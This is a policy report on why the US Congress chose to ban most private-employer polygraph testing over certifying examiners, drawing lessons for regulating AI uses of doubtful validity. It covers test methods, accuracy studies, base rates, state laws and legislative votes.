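# Banning or Certifying AI Uses of Doubtful Validity: Lessons from the US Polygraph Ban

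## The choice between a ban and a certificate, and how a polygraph works

A polygraph records a person's blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the recording to judge whether the answers are true. The instrument was first used to help investigate crimes, but by the 1980s most of the people who took the test were employees or job applicants of private companies. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, 1988) reports more than two million tests a year. Many scientists doubted that the test could distinguish liars from honest people, and in 1987 Congress had to decide what to do about its use.

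On November 4, 1987, the House of Representatives debated two proposals for regulating lie detector tests by private employers. According to the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987), Representatives Darden of Georgia and Young of Florida wanted to let companies keep testing under minimum federal standards. Their proposal set rules for how examiners were trained, what they could ask and how much weight employers could give the results. The rival bill barred most private employers from using lie detectors. The House rejected the standards by 242 votes to 169 and passed the ban by 254 to 158, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Votes Worker Polygraph Test Ban*. The resulting law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 (the 1988 Act), is a ban with exemptions.

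Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Sellers of some AI products claim, as polygraph examiners do, to infer a hidden state such as emotion or honesty from outward signs. Regulators may also want to approve frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) based on evaluations. These are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and they too may be of doubtful validity.

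### Prohibition, certification and the burden of proof

A prohibition forbids a whole class of uses without judging each product or user. Certification allows a use once a product, an operator or a model has met set conditions. Licensing, audits and pre-release approval are all forms of certification, as was the Darden-Young proposal. A third option is to make no rule. The Reagan administration came close to this in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1987), where it opposed the ban and preferred to leave the terms of private employment to the marketplace.

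In this report, a ban or certification rule covers a class of deployment, meaning a technology used for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Lie detection in hiring is one class, and lie detection in questioning a cashier about last night's missing takings is another, even if the same examiner uses the same machine. A ban on one class need not extend to every use of the technology. Legislators can also draw the line between classes in different places. The House bill made exceptions by industry, while the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources drew its line by type of test, banning those with little or no evidence of validity and regulating those with some.

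The choice also determines who must prove what. Under certification, sellers and operators must show that they meet the conditions. After that, anyone who objects to a result must show what went wrong. This works only if the conditions relate to whether the technology is valid. A polygraph examiner can hold a diploma, avoid forbidden questions and keep tidy records, and still use a method that cannot identify liars. Under a prohibition, sellers cannot win permission for individual products by meeting conditions. Anyone who wants the use must persuade the legislature to exempt a whole class of deployment.

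Without a rule, the person being tested bears the burden of proof. Representative Neal of North Carolina complained in the Congressional Record that employers who screened workers were in effect telling them, "We assume you are guilty and we want you to prove your innocence." Certifying examiners would not have addressed that complaint, because applicants would still have had to pass the test.

### The instrument and the examiner

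An Italian criminologist claimed in 1895 that changes in a suspect's blood pressure could reveal lies, and by the mid-1920s inventors had put together the basic parts of the modern polygraph. A cuff around the upper arm tracks blood pressure, tubes around the chest and abdomen track the rate and depth of breathing, and electrodes on the fingers measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. In the traditional machine, pens record all of these at once on a moving paper chart. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources found little debate over whether the sensors record these changes accurately. The dispute is over what an examiner can infer from them.

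Most of an examination is conversation. *Varieties of Polygraph Testing and Uses*, a chapter of a 1983 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the normal length as one to three hours. Each round of questions takes only a few minutes, partly because the blood pressure cuff becomes too uncomfortable after ten or twelve minutes. Before the first round, the examiner interviews the person and tries to convince them that any lie will show. This is meant to calm honest people and frighten liars, so that their charts differ more. Examiners often use a card trick to help convince the person. The person picks a numbered card, and the examiner asks about each possible number in turn, then shows them the chart with its jump at the right number. Some examiners have marked the cards to make sure the trick works, though federal agencies did not.

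The outcome therefore depends on both the sensors and how well the examiner manages the person. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a scientific committee for the US government, describes the result as a joint product of interrogation and measurement. An examiner who already suspects the person may unintentionally ask the questions or read the chart differently.

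Many workplace tests left out most of this. They often lasted no more than 15 minutes. F. Lee Bailey, a lawyer and well-known advocate of the polygraph, told the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources that tests so short did not deserve the name.

### How the questions work

Some people's bodies react much more strongly than others', so an examiner can learn very little from the size of one reaction. Examiners instead compare the same person's reactions to different questions, and the main test formats differ in what they use for comparison.

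The older format is the relevant-irrelevant technique. Relevant questions concern the matter at issue, such as "Did you take $750 from Jones' office?", while irrelevant questions are neutral, such as "Is today Tuesday?" If the person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions, the examiner concludes that they are lying. But anyone can tell which questions matter, so an honest clerk also has good reason to react more to an accusation of theft than to a question about the day of the week.

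Examiners nevertheless used a version of this format for most job applicants. *Varieties of Polygraph Testing and Uses* reproduces one commercial firm's list of 16 relevant questions, on topics ranging from undetected crimes and drug use to traffic citations. The examiner compared the reaction to each with the reactions to the neutral questions and the other relevant questions, presuming that an applicant would lie about only a few items.

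The control question technique tries to fix this weakness by adding questions about vaguer misdeeds of the same general kind, such as "Did you ever steal anything from a place where you worked?" Almost everyone has done something like this. In the interview before the test, the examiner steers the person towards answering no while leaving them uneasy about that answer. If the person admits to taking pencils home, the examiner may dismiss that as trivial or reword the question to exclude it, and stop them from confessing anything more. The examiner never tells the person which questions are the controls.

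In theory, an innocent person, who can truthfully deny stealing the $750, will worry more about the control question, while the thief will worry more about the question about the $750. In one common scoring method, the examiner compares each relevant question with the control question before it. For each sensor, a stronger reaction to the control question scores a plus, and a stronger reaction to the relevant question scores a minus. A total above one cutoff counts as truthful, below another as deceptive, and in between as inconclusive. The National Research Council points out that these cutoffs are policy choices, because moving them to catch more liars also means accusing more honest people.

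To pass the test, an innocent employee has to be more troubled by a vague question about the past than by an accusation that could get them fired, so one who has little on their conscience and a lot to lose may well fail.

### Why stress does not show lying

No known bodily response occurs only when people lie. Anger, fear, surprise, shame, embarrassment and resentment can all produce the changes that a polygraph records, so at best the chart shows that the person had an emotional reaction.

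The polygraph test rests on the theory that lying causes psychological arousal, which produces bodily changes that the instrument records and the examiner scores to reach a verdict. To infer a lie from the chart, the examiner must assume that nothing else in the session could have caused the same reaction. The National Research Council gives several reasons to doubt that assumption. A weapons scientist may react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, simply because the first is more alarming. Someone who has suffered from a false accusation before, or who senses that the examiner has already decided, may react with anger or fear. There is also some evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups show the reactions that examiners expect of liars.

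A polygraph can also miss a liar, who may feel little arousal or may have learned to alter the readings. More precise sensors would not fix either problem, because the body's response is itself ambiguous. For that reason, the National Research Council expected only modest gains from further work on polygraph technique.

### What it means for a test to work

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures, in the setting where they use it. A test can be consistent without being valid. A bathroom scale can give the same reading every day, for example, but it can't measure honesty. The National Research Council distinguishes two kinds of evidence for validity: a record of correct results in cases where somebody knows the truth independently, and a theory, supported by evidence, of why the test works. It gives the example of airport X-ray machines. Because physicists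 understand how materials show up in X-rays, operators have reason to expect the machines to reveal a weapon even if it is packed in a new way. The polygraph has no comparably strong theory behind it, so good results in one setting are a weak guide to its accuracy in another.

The remaining terms are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an employer tests 100 people, of whom 10 have stolen from the firm, and the results come out like this:

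| | Stole | Did not steal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Passed the test | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition being tested for, here 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 8 of the 10 thieves, or 80 percent. The 18 honest people who failed are false positives, and the 2 thieves who passed are false negatives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 8 of 26, or about 31 percent.

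The test in this example is right about 80 percent of thieves and 80 percent of honest people, but more than two-thirds of those who fail it are honest. If 50 of the 100 people were thieves instead of 10, the test would flag 40 thieves and 10 honest people, and its positive predictive value would be 80 percent. Representative Pat Williams of Montana, the ban's main sponsor, presented a similar calculation to the House. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are dishonest and the test is right 85 percent of the time, 220 people fail, 135 of them honest.

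### Screening and specific incidents

A screening test is given to many people when no particular incident or suspicion has prompted it, while a specific-incident test is given to a few suspects about one known event. This distinction matters more than the make of the machine or the skill of the examiner.

When money has gone missing from an office, the question "Did you take it?" has a definite answer that the suspect knows. Screening questions have to be general, because the examiner knows of no event to ask about. "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may trouble an employee who once carried a report down the road without wrapping it properly, but not a colleague who did the same. Neither can be sure whether the truthful answer is yes. The National Research Council saw no basis in psychophysiology for assuming that a format that works for a specific incident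 will work as well with such general questions. An employer who is hiring also has to use answers about the past to predict what the applicant will do.

Base rates also usually differ, because an investigator with grounds for suspicion has already narrowed the group to people who are more likely to be guilty, while a company that tests every applicant has not.

One polygraph format, the concealed information test, works only for known events. The examiner asks about details that only the culprit and the investigators should know, such as whether a burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room upstairs. If the wrong answers are as plausible as the right one, a person who knows nothing has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer. The chance of doing so on all of five such questions is 1 in 3,125. Examiners can't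 use this test to screen job applicants, because they have no specific event to ask about.

American employers mostly used polygraphs for screening. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources estimated that 70 percent of private-sector tests took place before hiring and another 15 percent were random tests of existing staff. The remaining 15 percent concerned a specific incident, and the committee found some evidence of validity only for these tests.

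## What the accuracy studies found and why base rates matter

The Senate committee's view that only specific-incident tests had any support matched the findings of *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a review published in November 1983 by Congress's research office, the Office of Technology Assessment. Supporters of the ban later drew on the review. A House committee had asked for it because the Reagan administration wanted to give polygraph tests to many more federal employees with access to secrets, so it covers criminal investigations and government screening rather than testing by shops and banks. Private examiners, however, used the same instrument and many of the same question formats.

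### The 1983 review

The Office's reviewers found 24 studies of the control question technique that met minimum scientific standards. Ten were field studies, which compare examiners' verdicts in real criminal cases with a confession, a court outcome or the judgment of a panel. The other 14 were laboratory experiments, in which researchers set up the deception themselves and so knew who was lying. All of them concerned specific incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment reported these averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

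| | Field studies | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly identified | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Guilty people wrongly cleared | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |
| Innocent people correctly identified | 76.0% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent people wrongly flagged | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |

The figures for each group do not add up to 100 percent because some tests were inconclusive. The Office counted these as failures because the examiner had not correctly identified the person. About a quarter of the laboratory tests were inconclusive, so a researcher who left them out, as some do, could report much higher accuracy from the same experiments.

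The Office refused to combine these results into one overall accuracy figure because polygraph testing varies too much and so did the studies. The test changes with the examiner's training, the people tested, the purpose and the questions, so results for one technique in one setting may not hold for another. The studies differed widely in quality and results. Examiners correctly identified only one in eight innocent people in one study and 94 percent in another. Average accuracy in six earlier reviews of field studies ranged from 64 to 98 percent. The Office did conclude that the control question technique detects deception better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that could be significant.

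The Office could conclude even less about screening, because it found only four studies directly relevant to screening employees for security, and all had serious limitations. In a 1975 study of applicants for government jobs, examiners largely agreed on how to read the charts, but nobody checked whether their readings were correct. A 1981 experiment detected 75 percent of deceptive responses, but its participants were students and the questions had nothing to do with national security. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the Office that it had classified research supporting its own program, but the Office did not review that research. Researchers had also done very little work on the relevant-irrelevant format, which examiners used for most job applicants.

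### The 2003 review

Twenty years later the National Research Council had more studies, but they had much the same gaps. It found 57 good enough to use in estimating accuracy. The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, and the seven field studies covered 582.

To compare studies that used different cutoffs, the Council calculated an accuracy index for each. The index is the area under a curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of honest people wrongly flagged at every possible cutoff. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious polygraph chart than a randomly chosen honest person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0.

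The National Research Council calculated that a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 correctly classifies about 82 percent of liars and 82 percent of honest people if its cutoff is set so that both groups have the same error rate. The index is therefore not the percentage of verdicts that are right.

The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies, but individual studies varied widely. With cutoffs that wrongly flagged about 10 percent of honest people, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The Council tried to explain the variation by test format, sample size, funding source and study date, but had little success. If anything, newer studies showed lower accuracy than older ones.

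The Council believed that even the medians were too high. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard the main US science funding agencies usually require. Laboratory participants had almost nothing to lose by failing. In the field, researchers often relied on confessions to establish who was guilty, which can make a useless test look excellent.

Suppose examiners ignored the charts and flipped a coin. They would fail about half of the guilty suspects and half of the innocent ones, then question only those who failed. Some of the guilty would confess. A researcher who collected only the cases that ended in a confession might find that the coin was right every time. The sample would leave out the guilty suspects who passed, because nobody questioned them, and the innocent ones who failed, because they had nothing to confess.

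The Council also drew on experience in medicine, where new diagnostic tests rarely perform as well in ordinary use as in their first trials. It could not estimate by how much the polygraph studies overstated accuracy. It concluded that specific-incident tests can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not trained to beat them.

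There was still little evidence on screening. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and it did not meet the Council's minimum standards. Its results corresponded to an index of 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the studies from which the Council extracted data.

A few experiments simulated screening by having participants commit a staged offense and then asking them general questions. One of these, run by the Defense Department's polygraph institute, had an accuracy index of 0.90. But when honest participants failed, the examiners looked for innocent explanations and dropped some of those participants from the study, which made false positives look rarer than they were.

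In several of the simulations, examiners could tell that a person was lying but not which question the person had lied about. In practice, an employee hiding something serious may confess to something minor when asked a follow-up about the wrong question, and the examiner may then stop asking. The Council concluded that polygraph screening is almost certainly less accurate than specific-incident testing.

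### The same test on suspects and on employees

Even if screening were as accurate as specific-incident testing, it would produce far more false accusations for each guilty person caught. The National Research Council showed this with a hypothetical test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected of real polygraph tests. When the cutoff is set to catch 80 percent of liars, the test also flags about 16 percent of honest people. In this example, examiners test 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and 10,000 national laboratory employees, 10 of whom are spies.

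| | Guilty suspects | Innocent suspects | Spies | Loyal employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 4,000 | 800 | 8 | 1,598 |
| Passed the test | 1,000 | 4,200 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

Among the suspects, 4,000 of the 4,800 people who fail are guilty, so the positive predictive value is 83 percent. Among the employees, 8 of the 1,606 who fail are spies, so the positive predictive value is 0.5 percent. The test has the same sensitivity in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of honest people. The results differ because the base rate is 1 in 2 among the suspects and 1 in 1,000 among the employees.

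A short formula shows how much each factor contributes:

innocent people flagged per guilty person caught = (share of innocent people flagged ÷ sensitivity) × (number of innocent people ÷ number of guilty people)

The number of honest people wrongly flagged for each guilty person caught is (0.16 ÷ 0.80) × 1, or 0.2, among the suspects and (0.16 ÷ 0.80) × 999, or about 200, among the employees. Better instruments and examiners can reduce only the ratio 0.16 ÷ 0.80, because the 999 comes from the rarity of spies. To flag just one honest employee for each spy caught, at the same sensitivity, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one honest employee in 1,250, instead of the example's one in about six.

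The Office of Technology Assessment had made the same point in 1983 with a more generous assumption. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty, a test that is right 95 percent of the time will probably catch that person but also flag 50 innocent people, so its positive predictive value is about 2 percent. A test that is 99 percent accurate would still flag ten innocent people for every guilty one. If 5 percent of employees are guilty, a test that is 95 percent accurate flags equal numbers of guilty and innocent people.

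Stealing from an employer is presumably much more common than spying, so the base-rate problem is less severe for a shop than for a weapons laboratory. In Representative Williams's example, fewer than two honest applicants fail for each dishonest applicant who fails. An employer with plenty of applicants might well accept that ratio, since the honest people it turns away bear most of the harm. The base-rate argument alone does not show that such an employer is acting irrationally. But the ratio gets worse if screening is less accurate than Williams assumed, as the Council's findings suggest.

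### Friendly thresholds

An agency can reduce false positives by moving the cutoff so that fewer people fail. The Council calls such a cutoff a "friendly" threshold and calls one that catches most liars "suspicious." If the laboratories in the example chose a cutoff that caught half of the spies, 340 loyal employees would fail instead of 1,598. With an even friendlier cutoff, 39 loyal employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

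With that last cutoff, about 99.5 percent of the verdicts are correct, but an examiner who passed all 10,000 employees without testing anybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. When the condition is rare, the percentage of correct verdicts is almost useless for judging whether a test can find it.

Some federal agencies appeared to use friendly thresholds, which flag few people. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report in which only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or gave the examiners substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff, and less than 1 percent had unresolved results. The Council thought that if Hanssen had been tested this way three times during his years of spying, he would probably have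 gone undetected until he had done considerable damage.

Setting the threshold to flag more people has caused trouble too. At one point the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and some waited years for a resolution. The Council judged that the Department of Energy, which tested staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, faced an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies.

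Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but usually for more common conditions. When they screen for very rare ones, they have either a far more accurate test than the polygraph or a better follow-up test for those who screen positive. The National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up test exists for lying. An agency that wants to separate 8 spies from 1,598 loyal employees has to investigate all of them by other means.

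### Deterrence and confessions

Many people who run polygraph programs would object that the test is useful even when the chart is wrong. People who expect a test may decide not to steal or spy, or not to apply for the job. Others confess when connected to the machine. The National Security Agency told the Office of Technology Assessment that it most valued the information people gave before and after the test, and that it did not use the polygraph to sort truth from deception as the police do.

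Experiments offer some support for this. In a "bogus pipeline" study, researchers attach people to an inert machine and tell them that it detects lies. In one study described by the National Research Council, researchers gave students advance information about how to answer a classroom test. Only 1 of 20 admitted this when questioned normally, compared with 13 of 20 when connected to the fake lie detector.

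Belief in lie detectors can produce confessions even when the machine does not work, as in the experiment, so a confession made during a polygraph test is poor evidence that the polygraph works. The Council would count a confession as evidence of the test's validity only if it came after the chart had correctly indicated a lie and the examiner had asked about that reaction. It knew of no data on how many confessions met this condition.

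The Department of Energy's screening program shows how counting confessions can mislead. Of the first 2,000 people tested, 85 showed significant reactions, and all 85 eventually admitted to some minor breach of security, such as "pillow talk". The program was meant to find serious breaches, so if none of the 85 was hiding anything worse, all of them were false positives. Some officials nevertheless took the admissions to mean that the test had made no false accusations.

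If minor breaches did count, the examiners would also have needed to question people who had passed. The Council had often heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor breach, so questioning those who passed might have produced just as many admissions, each revealing a false negative.

The case for deterrence relies mostly on anecdotes. The Council heard that Soviet handlers told John Walker, a naval officer who pleaded guilty to spying in 1985, to turn down any promotion that required a polygraph test. If the story is true, the test kept a spy out of some jobs, but he spied from another one. Testing may also lead honest people to avoid or leave an employer. The Council thought that polygraph screening probably had some deterrent value, but it found no direct scientific research on the question.

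This kind of usefulness matters to an employer who has caught a thief through a confession. But it depends on people believing in the test, and any device they believed in equally might work as well. It gives an employer no reason to treat a failed test as evidence against someone who has not confessed. The test can also be dangerous if the officials in charge believe in it. The Council met many who regarded a person who had passed as "cleared", and it worried that they would relax other precautions.

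### The profession's reply and the research since 2003

Polygraph researchers have a good answer to part of this criticism. Without an instrument, people can tell whether someone is lying only about 54 percent of the time, and police officers do no better. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, argue that the polygraph should be judged against unaided judgment. ("Comparison question test" is a newer name for the control question technique.) They calculate that a polygraph result adds information to an unaided judgment at almost any base rate.

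Their review is also much larger than the National Research Council's. It covers 138 datasets, 59 of which became available after the Council finished collecting studies. The researchers used a correlation to measure how closely verdicts matched the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement and an inconclusive result counts as halfway between right and wrong. The average was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91. That is slightly above the Council's medians, even though the Council's index did not penalize inconclusive results in the same way.

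The main disagreement is about whether such numbers hold outside the studies. The Council thought the research overstated real accuracy, while Honts and colleagues found a higher correlation in the field (0.76) than in experiments (0.64). Accuracy also rose when the people tested had more at stake. If that effect is real, laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy.

But when they analyzed the experiments separately, the stakes made no significant difference. The apparent effect came from comparing experiments with field studies, where confessions can hide errors. Their data therefore cannot show whether examiners do better when the stakes are high or whether researchers see fewer of the examiners' mistakes.

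Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) disagree. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, they reviewed the previous 15 years of research and concluded, as the Council had, that the technique has a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. They also use a thought experiment, similar to the coin example above, to show how a test that performs at chance could appear highly accurate. Honts and colleagues call most of Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's arguments unsupported speculation.

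In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, published its own review, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues. The review estimated average accuracy at 87 percent, excluding the roughly 13 percent of tests that were inconclusive. Accuracy was 89 percent for tests about a single incident and 85 percent for tests whose questions covered separate matters, as screening tests do.

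They acknowledged that relying on confessions may have inflated the results, and that they could not show that every technique recognizes honest people better than chance. They also warned about two techniques with nearly perfect scores, whose developers had taken part in the supporting studies. In one of those studies, an innocent participant confessed, and that study's researchers removed the person and reported perfect accuracy.

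Even if the profession's accuracy figures are right, screening for rare offenses remains a problem because most of the people flagged are innocent. Suppose a test catches 85 percent of liars and clears 85 percent of honest people. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, it would catch eight or nine spies and flag about 1,500 loyal employees. Gougler and colleagues suggest that examiners can improve on this with "successive hurdles", giving further tests to people who fail a broad screening test.

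If a narrower follow-up test were 89 percent accurate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the screening test, about 165 loyal employees would fail both, along with seven or eight spies. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves more than 20 innocent people for each spy. The assumption that the errors are unrelated is also optimistic, since someone who reacts strongly to a false accusation in the first test may well do so again in the second.

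The association's own rules set a lower standard for screening than for other tests. From 2012, it required members to use techniques with an average accuracy of at least 90 percent for results meant as evidence, and at least 80 percent for investigations. For screening, it endorsed any technique that research had shown to be significantly better than chance.

### Validity for a particular use

The polygraph's critics accept that it does better than chance when examiners ask about a known event, but its supporters do not claim that it is close to perfect, so none of these reviews supports calling it simply valid or invalid. Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment tests from their analysis, so their figures are of little use for judging the kind of test that most American workers took before the ban.

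The National Research Council wanted each use evaluated separately. Besides the base rate, it considered whether the examiner can ask about specific facts and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. These factors can conflict. Screening may be more promising for some groups than for laboratory staff. The Council discussed prisoners captured in Afghanistan in 2001, a sizable share of whom might have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators could ask them about the layout of particular training camps, which members would recognize and most other people would not.

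A test that is valid for one use is therefore not necessarily valid for another, so a regulator certifying polygraph testing would need separate evidence for each use. In 1983 there was some evidence for investigations of a known theft. For hiring, the regulator would need to know whether applicants with worse results later behaved worse at work. That is hard to find out when employers reject the people who fail, although they could still compare the scores of those they hire with their later conduct. In 2003 the Council knew of no study that had done so.

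## Why Congress rejected federal standards and chose a ban

In his dissent from the Senate committee's report, Senator Dan Quayle of Indiana wrote that he did not believe the polygraph was valid, but he opposed a ban because he did not want federal law to govern how private companies hire and fire. Most states already had polygraph laws, and much of the debate in Congress was about whether those laws had worked.

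### How many honest people failed

Representative Williams told the House that private employers had given 98 percent of the previous year's two million polygraph tests and that the annual total had tripled in ten years, according to the Congressional Record. A witness before the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources calculated that the tests wrongly labeled at least 400,000 honest workers a year as deceptive, and that this harmed them in their jobs or job searches.

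That figure equals 20 percent of all tests. To reach it, the tests would have to flag 21 percent of honest people if one in 20 of those tested was dishonest, or 25 percent if one in five was. Both rates are above the 1983 review's averages for specific-incident tests. Screening is probably less accurate, so the witness's figure is possible, but it is too high to be a safe minimum. It also requires that almost every wrongly failed test harmed the person who took it, and that nobody was wrongly failed twice.

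The committee expected its bill to keep 100,000 to 300,000 people a year from wrongly losing job opportunities. The committee planned to ban about 1.7 million of the two million tests, so its estimate implies that 6 to 18 percent of the banned tests led to such a loss.

Senators offered other numbers when they debated the bill in March 1988. The CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), a memo on what the bill meant for the agency, includes a partial transcript of the debate. Senator Heinz of Pennsylvania said that as many as 50,000 people a year were wrongly denied jobs or promotions, and Senator Simon of Illinois said at least 200,000. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a Republican who sponsored the bill with the Democrat Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, said 320,000. Hatch assumed that one person in five was guilty and that the test was right 85 percent of the time, but those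 assumptions give 240,000, not 320,000.

None of these speakers cited a count of real cases, but the argument for acting did not depend on a precise figure. If honest people took 1.6 million of the tests each year and wrongly failed only 5 percent of them, there would still be 80,000 wrongful failures a year.

### What the states had tried

The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources counted the state laws in early 1988:

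| Type of law | States |
|---|---|
| No law on polygraph tests at work | 9 |
| Most private employers may neither require nor request a test | 12, and the District of Columbia |
| Most private employers may request a test but not require one | 10 |
| Licensing of examiners, rules on how tests are used, or both | 19 |

Employers could easily get around even a strict state law. Maryland forbade employers to require a polygraph test, and one employer with stores in both Maryland and Virginia told the committee that no one had ever found it in violation of that law. A man at the same hearing had applied to that employer for a sales job in Maryland. When he declined to take a test, the company told him that it would assign him to a Virginia store, where he would have to take one. He then took the test in Maryland, from a Virginia examiner.

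A company in the District of Columbia could do much the same by transferring employees to a branch a few miles away in Virginia and firing those who then refused the test. Maryland did not license examiners, so an examiner there could ask questions that Virginia prohibited. The committee also found that states often failed to enforce their laws and that many workers did not know their rights.

The laws that banned requiring a test but allowed requesting one also did little to protect applicants who declined, because an employer with other applicants could hire one of them without giving a reason.

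Licensing did not reliably protect people either. Hatch told the Senate about Mary Braxton, who lived in Virginia, a state that licensed examiners. She had worked at a pottery store for five years and been promoted several times when her employer asked her to take a polygraph test. She passed, but her manager called her in for another test the next day. During the second session, the examiner wrote a statement that she had stolen $5 or $10 and threw the papers on the floor when she refused to sign. She eventually signed in return for a retest, which lasted about five minutes. The examiner gave the employer her signed confession but not the test results, and she lost her job. She later won a $21,000 judgment against the polygraph company but never collected any of it, because the examiner had left the state.

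Braxton's case shows an examiner using the session to extract a confession, which better training or a more accurate machine might not have prevented. She passed the first test, so her case does not show that the polygraph misread her. A single case also can't show how common such conduct was.

Supporters of regulation had a better example in Florida. Representative Young of Florida told the House that examiners there had given 300,000 tests in the previous year. The law required them to tell each person how to complain about the examiner's conduct, and the state had received one complaint.

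But complaints are a poor measure of errors. If 90 percent of those people were honest and the tests wrongly flagged 15 percent of them, about 40,000 honest people failed in Florida that year. Florida's procedure dealt with how examiners behaved, so even someone who knew the result was wrong would have had little to complain about if the examiner had been polite and followed the rules.

The committee received no evidence that employee theft cost businesses more in states that had banned polygraph testing, or that consumers paid higher prices there. Representative James Jeffords of Vermont, the senior Republican on the House Education and Labor Committee, said that losses in his state, which had a ban, were no greater than elsewhere. The comparison was weak because states differ in many ways that affect theft, and nobody presented a study that accounted for those differences. But if the polygraph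 prevented as much theft as its users believed, somebody should have been able to show a difference, and the businesses that opposed the ban had good reason to look for one.

### The votes from 1986 to 1988

The House considered minimum federal standards twice. On March 12, 1986, it rejected them by 241 votes to 173 and then passed a ban by 236 to 173, according to *99th Congress > House > Vote 479* and *99th Congress > House > Vote 481* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Senate committee then approved its own ban, but Congress adjourned before the full Senate could vote, so the House had to start again in 1987.

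| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 12, 1986 | House | Minimum federal standards | 173 | 241 |
| March 12, 1986 | House | Ban with industry exemptions | 236 | 173 |
| November 4, 1987 | House | Minimum federal standards | 169 | 242 |
| November 4, 1987 | House | Ban with industry exemptions | 254 | 158 |
| March 3, 1988 | Senate | Ban by type of test | 69 | 27 |

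Support for standards barely changed between the two House debates, while the majority for a ban grew from 63 votes to 96. Both Republicans and Democrats supported the ban, but the Reagan administration opposed it. The Senate passed the bill by the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the House vote of 254 out of 412 was only 62 percent. The CIA memo to the agency's officials incorrectly reported two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

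### The case for federal standards

Supporters of testing first pointed to employee theft. Representative Darden said that dishonest employees took more than ten times as much from banks as robbers did. In draft testimony for the Justice Department, *Statement of Stephen J. Markman Assistant Attorney General Office of Legal Policy*, Markman (1987) said that employee theft cost businesses $5 billion to $10 billion a year, based on a survey of department stores, hospitals and electronics manufacturers. He added that employees of pharmacies and drug wholesalers stole between half a million and a million doses of drugs a year.

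These figures show that employers had a serious problem, but they do not show how much of it polygraph tests prevented. Markman argued that employers would hardly have paid $50 or more for each test, and risked the goodwill of people they might want to hire, if the tests had given them no useful information.

Markman also asked what employers would use instead. Interviews and background checks can be more subjective than a polygraph test and just as intrusive. He thought lawmakers should compare the polygraph with these alternatives, rather than with a perfect test. This is probably the best argument on his side, because an employer who loses one imperfect method will still have to choose among applicants. But it needs evidence that the polygraph is better than the alternatives, and Markman acknowledged that scientists disagreed about how accurate it was.

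Darden and Young argued that Congress should correct abuses without ending the tests. Their proposal would have required examiners to set aside an hour for each test and limited them to ten tests a day. It would have banned questions about topics such as religion, politics and union membership, and stopped employers from rejecting or firing anyone solely because of a test result. States could have kept stricter laws. Darden said the proposal would also preserve honest employees' chance to clear themselves.

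Representative Steve Gunderson of Wisconsin took a position between theirs and the ban. In a statement printed in the House Committee on Education and Labor's hearing record, *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987), he questioned using polygraphs to screen applicants or to test employees without cause. He thought they were best used after a theft, and only on people who had had the opportunity to commit it.

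The Justice Department opposed both federal standards and a federal ban. Markman argued that states could try different rules, copy the ones that worked and limit the damage from those that failed. Some states might leave the matter to the market, while others might license examiners or ban the tests. State legislators also had good reason to protect workers, because workers could vote them out.

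Hatch replied that Congress had regulated employment for 50 years, through laws on wages, safety and discrimination, and that few of those laws would pass the department's test. He added that the department's own witness had conceded to the Senate committee that the department's opposition would weaken considerably if employers were crossing state lines to avoid polygraph bans. The Maryland case was an example of this. A state can't learn much from its own policy if employers can send its residents elsewhere for a polygraph.

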